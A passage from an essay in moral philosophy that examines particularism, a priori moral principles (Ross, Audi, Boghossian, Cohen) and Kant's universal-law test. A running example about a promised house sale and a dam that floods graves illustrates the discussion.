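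McKeever and Ridge also argue directly for principles. A wise person can reliably judge a wide range of new cases. They think this would be impossible unless the features that can serve as reasons were finite in number, and so were the conditions that enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this exaggerates how wise anyone is, and that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances. That objection is serious if our models are incomplete, because past success with familiar features is poor evidence about unfamiliar ones.

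Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, Marta gets little practical help. The exact principle may exist, but she may not be able to state it. She can use what they call a default principle, that a promise gives her a reason to keep it if other things are equal, but she still has to find out whether they are.

### Learning moral words without a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith are willing to accept that reasons shift with context, but they reject particularism about principles. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. Jackson and his co-authors argue that people could not do this unless wrong acts shared a pattern that learners could pick up. Particularists often deny that wrong acts share any pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls this the "shapeless" thesis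 and gives it a limited defence.

Some particularists answer by appealing to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a person can go on using a word correctly even if nobody can spell out the conditions for its use in other terms. "Funny" is a plausible example. Holton compares this to arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths of arithmetic, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic can't be learned. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because children learn arithmetic through a small set of rules for counting and calculating. They don't learn the truths that the axioms fail to yield by picking them up from examples.

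The learning argument makes it likely that moral words follow some pattern, but the pattern could be too long for anyone to state. The argument also gives an agent no way to check an unfamiliar case. If Marta learned about promises from cases in which nobody made threats, she may have picked up "keep your promises" or "keep the promises you freely made". Both rules fit everything she was taught, but they give different answers about a promise made under threat.

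### Holton's closing clause

Deductive logic creates a problem for anyone who wants to justify a verdict by principles that have exceptions. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when someone adds another premise. So if the threat overturns the conclusion that Marta ought to sell, that conclusion never followed from her promise and the rule about promises. Holton solves the problem by adding a clause he calls "That's it":

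1. Marta promised to sell the house.
2. If someone promised to do something, and that's it, she ought to do it.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore, Marta ought to sell the house.

"That's it" means that no true principle combines with the facts to form an argument that supersedes this one. One argument supersedes another if it describes the act more specifically and reaches an incompatible verdict. An argument that Marta promised under threat, and so need not sell, meets both conditions. The threat leaves the original argument valid but makes line 3 false.

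Holton can now hold that principles justify every true verdict, although no finite set of them justifies all the verdicts. Let v stand for a true moral verdict and X for a finite set of true principles. He accepts the first of these statements and rejects the second:

- ∀v ∃X (X and the non-moral facts entail v)
- ∃X ∀v (X and the non-moral facts entail v)

He calls this position "principled particularism". In the first statement, he counts "That's it" among the premises.

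The "that's it" clause has a technical problem, which Holton admits. Suppose someone proposes the false principle "if an act is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". To refute it, we need a killing of which "that's it" is true. But we can always take the correct principle against killing and add an irrelevant condition, such as "and grass is green". The padded principle is more specific and gives the opposite verdict, so it supersedes the false one. "That's it" is therefore never true, and we cannot refute the false principle. Holton replies that padded principles do not count as moral principles, though he has not worked out the details. Someone therefore has to judge that the colour of grass is irrelevant and that a threat is not, and people get such judgments wrong when their models are incomplete.

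In practice, Marta cannot verify line 3. Holton says that principles have a very limited role in discovering what to do, and that nobody can be certain that "that's it" is true. Suppose Marta can think of 20 independent defeaters, each with a 1 per cent chance of being present. The probability that none is present is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. That may be good enough for selling a house, but the calculation leaves out any defeater she has not thought of.

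Holton points out that utilitarians need a similar clause. A utilitarian needs to know that her list of pleasures and pains is complete, just as a guest who wants to talk to the most influential person at a party needs to know that her list includes everyone there. So particularists are not the only ones with the problem. But a utilitarian at least knows what kind of thing might be missing, while a particularist has to allow for missing facts of kinds she does not yet know to be relevant.

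### Hedging a principle by its rationale

Pekka Väyrynen, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, offers a more informative hedge for moral principles. It refers to the principle's rationale, which is whatever explains why a feature matters morally when it does. Suppose promises matter because they let people freely give one another assurance about what they will do. A promise then counts when it serves that purpose, and Marta's promise doesn't serve it because she did not give it freely. The principle covers the threat without listing it, and it could cover some defeaters nobody has thought of yet.

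Mark Lance and Margaret Little make a related proposal, that moral generalizations hold in privileged or normal conditions. Lying is wrong in those conditions, but the rule against it loses its point in a game where deception is part of the fun.

Unlike "That's it", a rationale can guide Marta in what to look for. But she has to know what the rationale is, and philosophers disagree about that. If promises matter only as free assurances, it makes no difference that Marta proposed the sale herself. If they also matter as a way for people to repair bad relations, it may make a difference, as Shiffrin thinks. Marta could also have the right rationale and miss a fact, such as a lie the agent told her about the dam. And she can learn only whether the promise counts from the hedged principle, so she still has to weigh it against her brother's needs.

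### Rules, judgment and predictability

Marta wants to keep her house, which makes her a poor judge of whether the agent really threatened her. McKeever and Ridge argue that principles help with this kind of bias, because people can adopt them before their own interests are at stake. Dancy recommends looking again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research from other fields that found simple rules mostly outperform expert judgment. This is some evidence for rules, but those researchers can compare predictions with outcomes, and nobody can check a moral verdict in quite that way. A particularist could also use rules to decide what to do, without believing that they state what makes acts right.

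Principles might also make people more predictable. Dancy disagrees. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* quotes him as saying that we can rely on people to do what is right without principles, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without principles of rationality. That is plausible for Marta's neighbours, who have known her for years, but much less so for a river authority whose officials she has never met.

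### Williams and the demand for ethical theory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether ethical theory has any authority. According to Cueni and Queloz's *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?* (2021), he thought that people can rationally settle a conflict between their values by judging the case in front of them, and that reason does not require a system. If so, a theory that tells them to give up a firm conviction needs another source of authority. Williams also thought that theory often leads people to criticize the wrong thing. A racist may apply reasons unequally, but that is hardly what is most wrong with racism. We learn more by asking what he is actually doing and whose interests his stated reasons serve.

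Martha Nussbaum replied that Williams seemed to imagine a world of people like himself, alert and self-critical. She argued that most people already live by crude theories and need good theories to replace the bad ones. Cueni and Queloz agree that the need is real but deny that it always calls for a theory. Someone who objects to needless suffering can see, without a theory of ethics, that industrial meat production conflicts with her view.

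They trace the demand for theory to a practical need to settle disputes without violence among people whose values conflict. Whoever settles these disputes needs power. In a village, people may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it. In a large modern society, people cannot know the officials and no longer accept an appeal to divine authority, so they want evidence that the decision is reasonable and impartial. Officials can provide this evidence by stating their principles and applying them consistently.

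How much theory this requires depends on who has to justify a decision, which cases they have to cover, and whom they have to convince. At one extreme, everyone would have to decide every conceivable case consistently, in terms that make sense to anyone, which would take something like utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Cueni and Queloz think the practical problem calls for much less. Public officials have to decide only the cases that actually arise, consistently with past cases and in terms that make sense to members of their community, and even the United States Supreme Court does no more than this.

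Courts can also work with principles of the kind Holton describes. He suggests that every legal decision contains an implicit "that's it", and that a later court that distinguishes the case usually denies that clause. Judges can therefore justify their decisions without having foreseen every exception.

Williams did not want even this weaker demand to govern private life. He thought that a worthwhile life requires people to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". Cueni and Queloz see a trade-off, because people also need some protection against their own biases in private life. They leave each society to decide how far public standards should reach.

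Their account explains well why a river authority owes Marta stated reasons, and why it can give them without a finished moral theory. It is less convincing about which reasons are good enough. If earlier dam-builders ignored fisheries, an authority that follows precedent will ignore hers. If the river crosses a border, the fishers in the next country are outside the authority's community, so it could meet the weaker demand without justifying anything to them. Anyone who objects to either result must argue that those losses or those people count, and precedent cannot supply that argument.

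## The case for moral principles known independently of experience

Cueni and Queloz's account gives the fishers across the border no argument that their losses count. Rationalists think reason can supply one. If no person's good is more important than anyone else's, the foreign fishers' losses count as much as equal losses in the town, whatever earlier authorities decided. Rationalists also think nothing the river authority learned about the river could disprove this principle.

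Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, describes how the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared morality with arithmetic. Parfit thought that, whatever our world is like, we have reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 and reason to care about certain things. He held that some normative truths would remain in a universe without stars, planets or people. If he was right, basic moral principles do not describe anything that might have been different, and Cilliers and his colleagues were wrong about where the weakness of moral theory lies.

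### Self-evidence in Ross and Audi

Rationalists who do not try to prove their basic principles usually call them self-evident. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is self-evident if anyone who understands it has enough justification to know it. People can also know a priori whatever they can prove from self-evident premises by self-evidently valid steps.

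Ross thought that a self-evident moral principle is evident to people who not only understand it but have also reached "sufficient mental maturity" and given it enough attention. A child who has just been told that she must keep her promises may understand the rule but have no reason to believe it except her parents' word. A principle can therefore be self-evident without being obvious. Ross compared such principles to the axioms of mathematics and said that we rely on the same faculty of reason in ethics and mathematics.

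Ross's principles specify what he called prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, making up for harm one has done, and not harming others. A prima facie duty is one a person ought to carry out unless there is a weightier consideration against it. Ross thought that people often reach these principles through examples. Marta might see that she owed something when she promised to repay a loan, and again when she promised to mend a net, and then see that promises matter in general. The cases help her understand the principle well enough to see that it is true. They are not evidence for it in the way that white swans are evidence that all swans are white.

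Ross considered these principles certain, but he did not think anyone could be certain what to do overall. He called such verdicts "probable opinion", because a person's final duty depends on everything about the act, and she can never be sure she has noticed every feature that matters. Duties can also conflict, and he thought no general ranking settles which one takes priority. Nor did he claim that his list of duties was complete. A planner who follows Ross can be certain that harming the fishers counts against the dam while remaining unsure whether to build it and open to learning that something else matters too.

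Ross's view is probably the most defensible form of rationalism about basic principles, because it already allows for most of what Cilliers says about hard cases. Ross also claims much less than utilitarians do. The part he considers certain covers which considerations count, and the planners have to judge how much each one counts.

Even the self-evidence of Ross's prima facie principles is open to doubt. "Keeping a promise is prima facie right" looks self-evident until someone considers a promise Marta made to a man because he threatened to burn down her house. If that promise has no moral force at all, the principle must cover only promises made freely. Ross could reply that anyone who accepted the simpler version had not yet given it enough attention. But then nobody can tell by introspection whether she has given a principle enough attention, so the certainty Ross offers is hard to rely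 on.

Robert Audi, a contemporary American philosopher, defends a more modest version. Ross said that self-evident principles cannot be proved, while Audi says only that they don't need proof. He also thinks that a person can know such a principle without noticing that it is self-evident. Knowing it requires "adequate understanding", which is more than knowing what the words mean. For example, many people at first reject the claim that a child can be borne by its grandmother. In the Greek story, Jocasta gave birth to Oedipus and later had children by him, so she was both their mother and their grandmother. Audi explains disagreement about moral principles among reasonable people by pointing out that someone can understand every word of a self-evident claim and still reject it.

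Audi treats an intuition, the experience of a claim's seeming true, as a fallible guide like eyesight. The philosopher George Bealer gives an example from mathematics of a claim that still seems true to him although he knows it leads to a contradiction. The claim is that for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The contradiction arises because the set of all things that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

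Mathematicians discovered their mistake because the axiom led to a contradiction. A false moral principle may never lead to one. For example, a planner can believe all her life, without inconsistency, that only the townspeople's losses count. The comparison with mathematics is also less reassuring than Ross thought, because mathematicians do not find all their axioms evident. Lane cites the logician George Boolos, who doubted that the very largest infinities exist, although the standard axioms of set theory imply that they do. Boolos admitted that he had no very good evidence against them, but he thought people who accept the axioms should give him better reasons.

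Adequate understanding also depends on having the right concepts. Even if the claim that people owe respect to the dead is self-evident, it will not be evident to planners who see the burial ground only as land with a price. People acquire concepts through experience, so experience largely determines which moral principles they can find evident.

### Boghossian's argument that some moral knowledge is not about meanings

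A sceptic might suspect that the only moral claims anyone can know a priori are empty ones like "murder is wrong". The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against this in *Normative Principles Are Synthetic A Priori* (2021). A moral principle, in the sense that matters here, connects a non-moral description with a moral verdict, as in "if an act causes pain just for fun, it is wrong". In outline, the argument is this:

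1. Some people have justified beliefs in moral principles.
2. Experience does not provide the justification.
3. So the justification is a priori.
4. If understanding a principle were enough to justify believing it, the principle would be analytic.
5. Understanding a moral principle is not enough to justify believing it.
6. So some beliefs have a priori justification without being analytic.

The argument for step 2 is that people can agree on everything they could observe and still disagree morally. Lane describes a version by the philosopher Patrick Clipsham. If Jack and Jill disagree about whether an animal is a horse, they can agree on a definition and examine the animal. But if they disagree about torturing a terrorist to save lives, they may already agree on what the torture would involve and how many lives it would save, so further observation seems unlikely to help.

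Philosophers known as Cornell realists would reject step 2. They think that people observe moral facts much as trained physicists observe particles. A physicist who looks at a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber sees at once that a positron has passed, although she could not do so without her theories. Similarly, people who saw the photographs of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, judged at once that the guards' treatment of them was wrong. But if people make that judgment only because they already accept some moral theory, they also need to justify the theory. Cornell realists say that the theory and the observations justify each other by fitting together, but Boghossian's argument assumes that this is not enough.

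Step 5 relies on two older ideas. The first is Hume's Law, which says that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If "causing pain for fun is wrong" were true because of what "wrong" means, then "he is causing pain for fun" would be enough to establish that he is acting wrongly, and Hume's Law would be false. The second is G. E. Moore's open-question argument of 1903. Someone who understands the word "triangle" cannot sensibly ask whether a triangle has three angles, but someone who understands "good" can sensibly ask whether a thing that brings pleasure is good, for example when the pleasure is in another person's misfortune. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "brings pleasure", and thought that the same test would defeat any similar definition.

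Boghossian argues that Moore's argument does not fully establish Hume's Law. He distinguishes several ways in which meaning could justify a moral principle. The moral word might be short for a non-moral description. Or accepting the principle might be part of having the concept, so that anyone who rejected it would not be thinking about wrongness. He holds that a modified version of Moore's argument defeats both ideas. But understanding the principle might also give a person good grounds for accepting it, even if she could understand it and still reject it. Moore's argument does not rule this out, because a question can sound open and still be answerable by thinking hard enough about the words. Audi's example is "can a child be borne by its grandmother?"

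Boghossian therefore gives a separate argument against that last possibility. A comparison also makes his conclusion plausible. We can settle the question about the grandmother just by thinking about what "grandmother" and "borne" mean. But suppose one planner thinks flooding graves is wrong only if it hurts the living, and another thinks it is wrong in any case. Both use "wrong" to condemn acts and to guide their own choices, and neither seems to have overlooked anything about what the word means. If either planner's belief is justified, the justification must come from something other than the meaning of "wrong".

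Intuition is the obvious candidate for justifying such principles, but an intuition is itself an experience, so a belief that depends on one is not strictly independent of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a belief counts as a priori only if we make an exception for this kind of experience. Rationalists can make that exception, but they then have to explain why the fact that a claim seems true is evidence for it.

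The argument also assumes that some moral beliefs are justified, which a sceptic can deny while accepting all the reasoning. Even with that assumption, the argument establishes only what kind of justification moral principles have, not which principles have it.

### Cohen's argument from promises to ultimate principles

G. A. Cohen's argument does not depend on intuition or on a theory of meaning. Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argues that anyone who supports a principle with facts is already relying on a principle that no fact supports. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, he defines a principle as a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. His argument has three premises:

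1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more ultimate principle, which holds whether or not that fact does.
3. The series of explanations comes to an end.

The conclusion is that if facts support any principles, there are principles that no facts support. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, set out Cohen's own example, which starts from an ordinary rule about promises:

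- We should keep our promises, because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep their promises.
- That fact matters because we should help people to pursue their projects.
- We should help them to do so because they can be happy only if they can pursue their projects.
- That fact matters because we should promote people's happiness.

Someone who believes that we should help people with their projects believes it whether or not promises are useful for doing so. If psychologists found that people could be happy without projects, she might give up this principle, but she would have no reason to give up the principle about happiness. Perhaps no fact supports the principle about happiness. If some fact does, the same reasoning applies again.

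Cohen gives two reasons to think that the series ends. First, few people will believe that there are infinitely many principles of the relevant kind. Second, a person who had to keep citing further principles forever would not know why she held the ones she started with, whereas Cohen is concerned with people who clearly grasp their principles and their reasons for them. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) describes the process as a search for increasingly general principles, which stops at one that depends on no factual assumptions.

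This gives rationalists an answer to the claim that a better model might refute a moral theory. If the river authority drops a rule when it learns about the fishery, Cohen would ask why the fishery was a reason to drop it. The answer will be a principle such as "people's livelihoods matter", which the discovery did not refute.

Ypi (2012) argues that the series does not have to end, and compares Cohen's argument with Plato's Third Man puzzle. If all large things are large because they share in a single Form, Largeness, and Largeness is itself large, then another Form seems to be needed to explain why Largeness and the other large things are all large, and so on. Cohen's argument faces a similar regress if every relation of support needs a further principle to explain it. We could ask why "we should promote happiness", together with the fact about projects, supports helping people with their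 projects, and then ask the same about the answer. Cohen's best reply is probably that moving from the principle and the fact to the conclusion is ordinary reasoning. If we ought to promote happiness, and helping people with their projects promotes it, nothing further needs explaining.

A person could also deny that her explanations form a series. If her principles and judgments about cases all support one another, as the Cornell realists think, her explanations may never reach a principle that supports the rest without needing support itself.

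### What Cohen's argument leaves open

Cohen presents his thesis as a conditional about what people are committed to if they think that facts support principles. So his argument does not show that any ultimate principles are true, or that anyone knows them. Cohen believed that some are true, but he did not think his argument showed this, and he stayed neutral about what moral truth is.

A principle can also be insensitive to facts without being known a priori, because fact-insensitivity concerns what supports the principle, not how a person is justified in believing it. For example, a man may accept the fact-insensitive principle "promote happiness" only on his teacher's testimony. Experience can also lead people to replace one ultimate principle with another. A planner who ends her series with "promote happiness" may come to know a family whose ancestors are buried in the valley and decide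 that the dead have claims of their own. Cohen's argument allows for this, because knowing the family helped her see something she could not see before but did not give her a fact that supports her new principle in his sense.

The principle at the end may also have very little content. "Do whatever is best" and "give people what they are due" don't rest on any facts, but the authority can't work out from either one whether the graves count.

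We can mechanically turn any principle that depends on a fact into one that doesn't by making the fact a condition. For example, "Keep your promises" depends on whether people need promises for their projects. Adding that need as a condition gives "If people need promises for their projects, keep your promises", which is fact-insensitive because it makes no claim about whether they need them. But this new principle only restates the support that Cohen wanted to explain, and doesn't explain why people's projects matter.

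Conditional principles of this kind don't help people with incomplete models. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts could bear on a decision about a dam. They can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A principle that gave a separate verdict for each combination would never change, since a discovery could only show which combination is the actual one. But nobody could write out that principle without having already thought of all 20 facts, and the planners had not thought of the graves. Cohen can reply that a real ultimate principle is general and covers facts that nobody has thought of. That is true of "promote happiness", but whether that principle is right depends on whether happiness is all that matters.

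### Miller, Pogge, and Ronzoni and Valentini

Pogge's (2008) distinction between internal and external fact-sensitivity, in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, helps to separate these cases. A principle is internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if its status as a principle depends on them. "If people need promises, keep them" is only internally fact-sensitive. So a rationalist who says that her principles do not depend on facts may still hold principles that require completely different actions in different worlds.

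David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, objects to Cohen's idea of support in "Political Philosophy for Earthlings" (2008). He argues that a fact can be a presupposition of a principle without being a reason for it. For example, nobody defends property rules by pointing out that people need things that can run out, but if nothing could run out, it is hard to see what the rules would be for. Miller thinks principles of justice depend on facts about human life in this weaker way.

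Cohen could answer that a presupposition also needs explaining, and that whatever explains why scarcity matters to property will be a principle that does not presuppose scarcity. Miller's point still has some force against confident rationalists, because people have tested their moral principles only on creatures and circumstances much like their own. Even if Cohen is right about how the principles support one another, people have little reason to trust those principles in a very different world.

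Ronzoni and Valentini accept the structure of Cohen's argument and deny that the last principle has to tell anyone how to act. They are defending constructivists, who think that principles are valid because a suitable procedure would produce them. The best-known example is John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what their own place in society will be. Ronzoni and Valentini begin with a rule about theorizing and work towards action:

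1. When theorizing, do not start from assumptions that go beyond what you can plausibly claim to know.
2. Nobody has a compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, or that they do not.
3. So do not rest principles on the claim that such facts exist.
4. A constructive procedure is the best way to justify principles without that claim.
5. So act on the principles that the procedure produces.

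Only lines 2 and 4 are facts, and no fact supports line 1. But line 1 is about how to theorize, not what to do. Cohen foresaw this kind of reply and argued that constructivists always bring in moral content somewhere. Rawls, for example, does so by regarding people as free and equal.

Ronzoni and Valentini answer with a story about three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to receive more, and the third wants equality. None can prove the others wrong. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that it would therefore be irrational for any of the three to impose a view on the rest, and that they have to look for rules everyone could accept. On this view, treating everyone as free and equal follows from the three people's shared ignorance and needs no moral premise. Ronzoni and Valentini think any plausible version of this procedure would rule out torturing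 people for fun, but accept that different versions will disagree on other matters.

The step from ignorance to equality is doubtful. The man who wants more for the ginger-haired can admit that he has no proof and ask why he should act only on principles that others can accept. The answer that he owes them a justification is a moral claim. Ronzoni and Valentini say it is a requirement of reason, and suspect that a dispute about whether to call line 1 "substantive" would be merely verbal. But the dispute is not verbal for the river authority, because its officials cannot determine from line 1 whether people not yet born are among those who must be able to accept the dam. Ronzoni and Valentini also admit that they have only sketched how a rule about theorizing could lead to principles for action.

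Even if their sketch could be completed, it would not help the rationalist much, because every principle about what to do would depend on line 2, which is a fact about how little anyone has proved so far. A convincing proof in moral philosophy would remove the reason for using the procedure.

### Whether the definite principles are a priori

In a thesis written at Birkbeck, University of London, Lane more directly attacks the claim that people can know the basic principles without experience. We know from accident figures that drink-driving kills people, but to conclude that it is wrong, we also need the premise that it is wrong to cause deaths in this way. Lane's argument is about premises of that kind, which supply what Lane calls the normative content of a moral claim. It does not rely on the familiar point that we need facts to apply a principle.

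"Core" moral propositions are the smallest set of true propositions that can justify all the other true moral propositions. A proposition is "determinate" if it is clear when its terms apply. For example, "humans should never drink-drive" is fairly determinate, whereas "humans should generally be nice to other humans" is not. Core-apriorists believe that people can establish the normative content of every knowable, determinate core proposition a priori. Lane argues that people cannot do this for at least one such proposition.

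Lane examines particular theories and argues that each faces a dilemma. Either its core principles are too vague to justify definite verdicts, or people use empirical information to make them definite. One example is the axiom that a rational person ought to aim at good generally, and not only at some part of it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought this was self-evident, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have recently defended it. A woman who drives home drunk from a party is aiming only at her own good, so the axiom seems to condemn her. But Lane argues that people need a fuller theory to use the axiom. They might judge each act by its consequences, or follow the rules that have the best consequences. They choose between these partly on empirical grounds, such as how hard it is to calculate the effects of every act and how many rules a person can follow.

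A utilitarian can use Bales's distinction to resist this. If Sidgwick's axiom is a criterion of rightness, facts about human limits affect only the procedure people should use and cannot make the axiom more or less definite. The reply is weaker against people who hold that following the best rules makes an act right, and it doesn't specify what "good" includes.

Lane makes a similar objection to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who think moral words get their meaning from a network of widely accepted claims, such as that pain is bad. On their view, rightness is whatever property best fits the role that "right" has in this network once people have corrected its mistakes. Lane replies that we have to investigate what people believe to find out what that role is. Jackson and Pettit might say that learning how people use "right" is only a way of acquiring the concept, which does not count against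 a priori knowledge. But their view relies on the corrected network, and experience would very likely play some part in correcting it.

Lane examines four theories and does not claim to have refuted every possible one. Some principles survive the test. Lane finds it very difficult to see how people could know only through experience that morality is objective, or that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Neither principle guides action. This fits the suspicion that principles become less independent of experience as they become more useful, though four cases are not enough to establish it. Lane's argument also needs only one exception to succeed, so even if it does, "it is wrong to torture people for fun" could be definite and known a priori.

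### Sepielli's rejection of outside foundations

All these arguments leave rationalists with the problem of where justification should stop. Ross stops at self-evident principles, and Cohen stops at principles that no fact supports. A critic can ask what makes those principles true, and why anyone should trust the intuitions behind them. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks these questions need no answer from outside ethics. In *Pragmatist Quietism* (2022), he argues that moral claims can be objectively true without support from metaphysics or the philosophy of language.

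Suppose someone asks why torture is wrong. We can say that it causes terrible pain and breaks a person's will. If she asks why terrible pain matters, we can describe what it is like to feel it. These are moral reasons, and Sepielli thinks they are the right kind to give. Ethics never depended on a further fact that has no moral content and still guarantees that pain matters, and Hume's Law gives us some reason to expect that no such fact exists.

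Sepielli's view lets rationalists say that torture is wrong without first explaining how the mind detects moral truths that would hold in an empty universe, which they find hard to do. But if only moral argument supports a principle, moral argument can also overturn it, and people often make new moral arguments after meeting new cases. A family who visits the valley every year can tell the planners why the graves matter to them, and a planner who listens may change her mind about what counts as a loss. Another planner may listen and be unmoved. On Sepielli's view, one of the two can still be mistaken, but the family has no proof from outside ethics to offer the second planner and can only tell him more about why the graves matter.

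## Attempts to derive moral content from reason or agency

Some philosophers hope to show that anyone who reasons about what to do, or who acts at all, is committed to certain moral principles and contradicts himself if he rejects them, even if moral concerns don't move him. If they are right, no discovery about the world could overturn those principles, because people would have to reason and act to respond to it.

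### Kant's test and the false promise

Kant thought that a moral principle has to bind every rational being, so it cannot depend on what anyone happens to want. Once we set those wants aside, all that remains of a principle is its form, that of a law that holds for everyone. Kant turned this idea into a test, the formula of universal law, under which people may act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person takes herself to be acting on, including what she will do and her purpose in doing it.

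This reasoning has a gap. An egoist can agree that a moral law must hold for everyone and propose "everyone should pursue his own interests" as the law. Without a further argument, he doesn't have to accept a test of what he can will. But most of the debate is about whether the test gives the right results.

Kant's best-known example is a man who wants to borrow money that he knows he can never repay. He applies the test like this:

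1. He states his maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will."
2. He turns the maxim into a law of nature, so that everyone who needs money makes such promises.
3. He imagines acting on his maxim in that world. Kant thought that people there would laugh at promises to repay, so nobody could get money by making one.
4. He sees that his plan relies on a lender believing him, while the law would ensure that no lender does.
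5. He cannot will both, so he may not make the promise.

Some maxims fail the test in a different way. A rich man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world in which nobody helps anybody, and Kant admitted that the human race could survive in it. But the rich man cannot will that world, because he will sometimes need help himself. Kant thought that maxims like the borrower's give rise to strict duties, which allow no exceptions to suit our inclinations. The duty to help others is wider and leaves people some choice about when and how much to help.

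Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. On the logical reading, false promises would be impossible if every borrower made them, because there would be no practice of promising. This reading has trouble with murder, since people can kill each other whatever practices they have. Christine Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did the same. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) applies this reading to a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did so, her own mother might have killed her as a baby, so she could not count on being alive to sleep. The verdict is right, but the explanation seems to miss that killing the children is wrong because of what it does to them.

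### Whether universal lying would end promising

Critics have also attacked step 3. Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, points out that even dishonest people lie only when they expect to gain by it, not every time they are short of money. If everyone adopted that maxim, many borrowers would still repay their loans, for example to win a lender's trust before asking for a larger sum. Suppose that 20 per cent of promises were false and nobody could tell which. Any given promise would still have a 0.8 probability of being true, so a lender who charged 25 per cent interest would break even, getting back an average of 0.8 × 125 = 100 for every 100 lent.

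Sesardić adds that even if all promises were worthless, some people would not notice. There would always be children who had not yet learned to distrust promises, and adults who believed a convincing story. And a lender who trusted nobody could still lend if she expected to recover the money in court.

How far these objections succeed depends on how common false promises are. If 80 per cent of promises were false, our lender would have to charge 400 per cent interest to break even. Honest borrowers would refuse those terms, but liars would accept them because they never meant to repay. Lending on trust might then collapse, as Kant expected, but we could find out only by studying lenders and borrowers. Kant's test may be a priori, but its result for false promises depends on a prediction about human behaviour, which experience could prove wrong.

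*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) makes this reliance on facts explicit, using a logic built for the practical reading. In its example, Karli needs money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan. Olson derives a contradiction from the test and three background facts: someone else also wants money to travel, a promise gets Karli the money only if Jan believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

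The last of these assumptions is much too strong, because people believe promises every day even though many people lie. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional failures, and says that the logic will need ways to express "few" and "most". Taken literally, the assumption also makes the universal law unnecessary, because if a single false promise anywhere destroyed all belief in promises, Karli's own lie would defeat itself, whatever anyone else did.

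### The charge that the test is empty

The most famous objection to Kant's test concerns his example of a deposit. A man holds property that someone left with him, and nobody can prove that he received it. Kant argued that he may not keep it, because a law allowing everyone to deny such deposits would lead nobody to make any, and so would destroy itself. G. W. F. Hegel's 1803 essay *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* asks what contradiction there is in a world without deposits. "Property is property" is a tautology, but so is "non-property is non-property", and reason alone gives no grounds for preferring either. Someone who takes property for granted will find theft inconsistent with it, but Kant still needed to prove that there should be property.

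Hegel concluded that people could use this method to turn any arrangement into a moral law. Kausar (2019), in *Hegel’s Empty Formalism Critique*, explains the charge as a dilemma. Kant can derive duties from the test only by adding principles with content, but his commitment to form alone forbids this.

Hegel also thought that the test rules out good maxims. If everyone helped the poor, he argued, then either there would be no poor people left or everyone would be poor and nobody could help. In both cases the maxim "help the poor" cancels itself. He said the same about defending one's country against its enemies.

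Kantians can reply that people bring plans to the test, so their maxims already have content and the test is not meant to create it. The man with the deposit plans to get rich from the practice of entrusting goods to others. He needs that practice, so he cannot also will a law that would end it, and the test does not have to show that property ought to exist. The test then works much like logical consistency, which rules out some combinations of beliefs but does not determine what people should believe. The practical reading also answers the objection about the poor. Someone who helps poor people wants them not to be poor, so if universal help ended poverty, she would have achieved her purpose.

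This reply saves the test as a check on people's plans, but much of Hegel's objection stands. Suppose another man denies having received a deposit because he wants to end private property. If everyone did this, people would stop entrusting goods to each other, which is what he wants. So his plan passes the practical version of the test while the greedy man's fails, although the owner loses the same goods to either of them. To condemn both men, we have to assume that the owner has a right to the goods.

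The test also does not help the planners decide what to do about the graves. Suppose their maxim is "flood burial grounds when we need electricity". If every authority did this, dams would still produce electricity, so the maxim does not defeat its own purpose. The planners might lose their own family graves, but unless every rational being has to care about graves, that loss would not conflict with anything they have to will. Kant could rely on the need for help because everyone needs help at some point, but not everyone cares about graves.

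### Choosing the maxim

When the universalization test takes its content from maxims, its verdict depends on how a person describes what she is doing. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes, presumably because too few people share the name for their lies to destroy trust. To exclude it on the grounds that names are irrelevant, we need an account of which circumstances are morally relevant, and the test does not provide one.

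A bad description can also make a harmless act fail the test. Some critics object that the test forbids a man to marry a man, because people would stop having children if all men did so. Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. This answer is sensible, but it relies on knowing what marriage is for. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder and might pass. Olson also notes that philosophers have argued that choosing the proper description still takes moral judgment.

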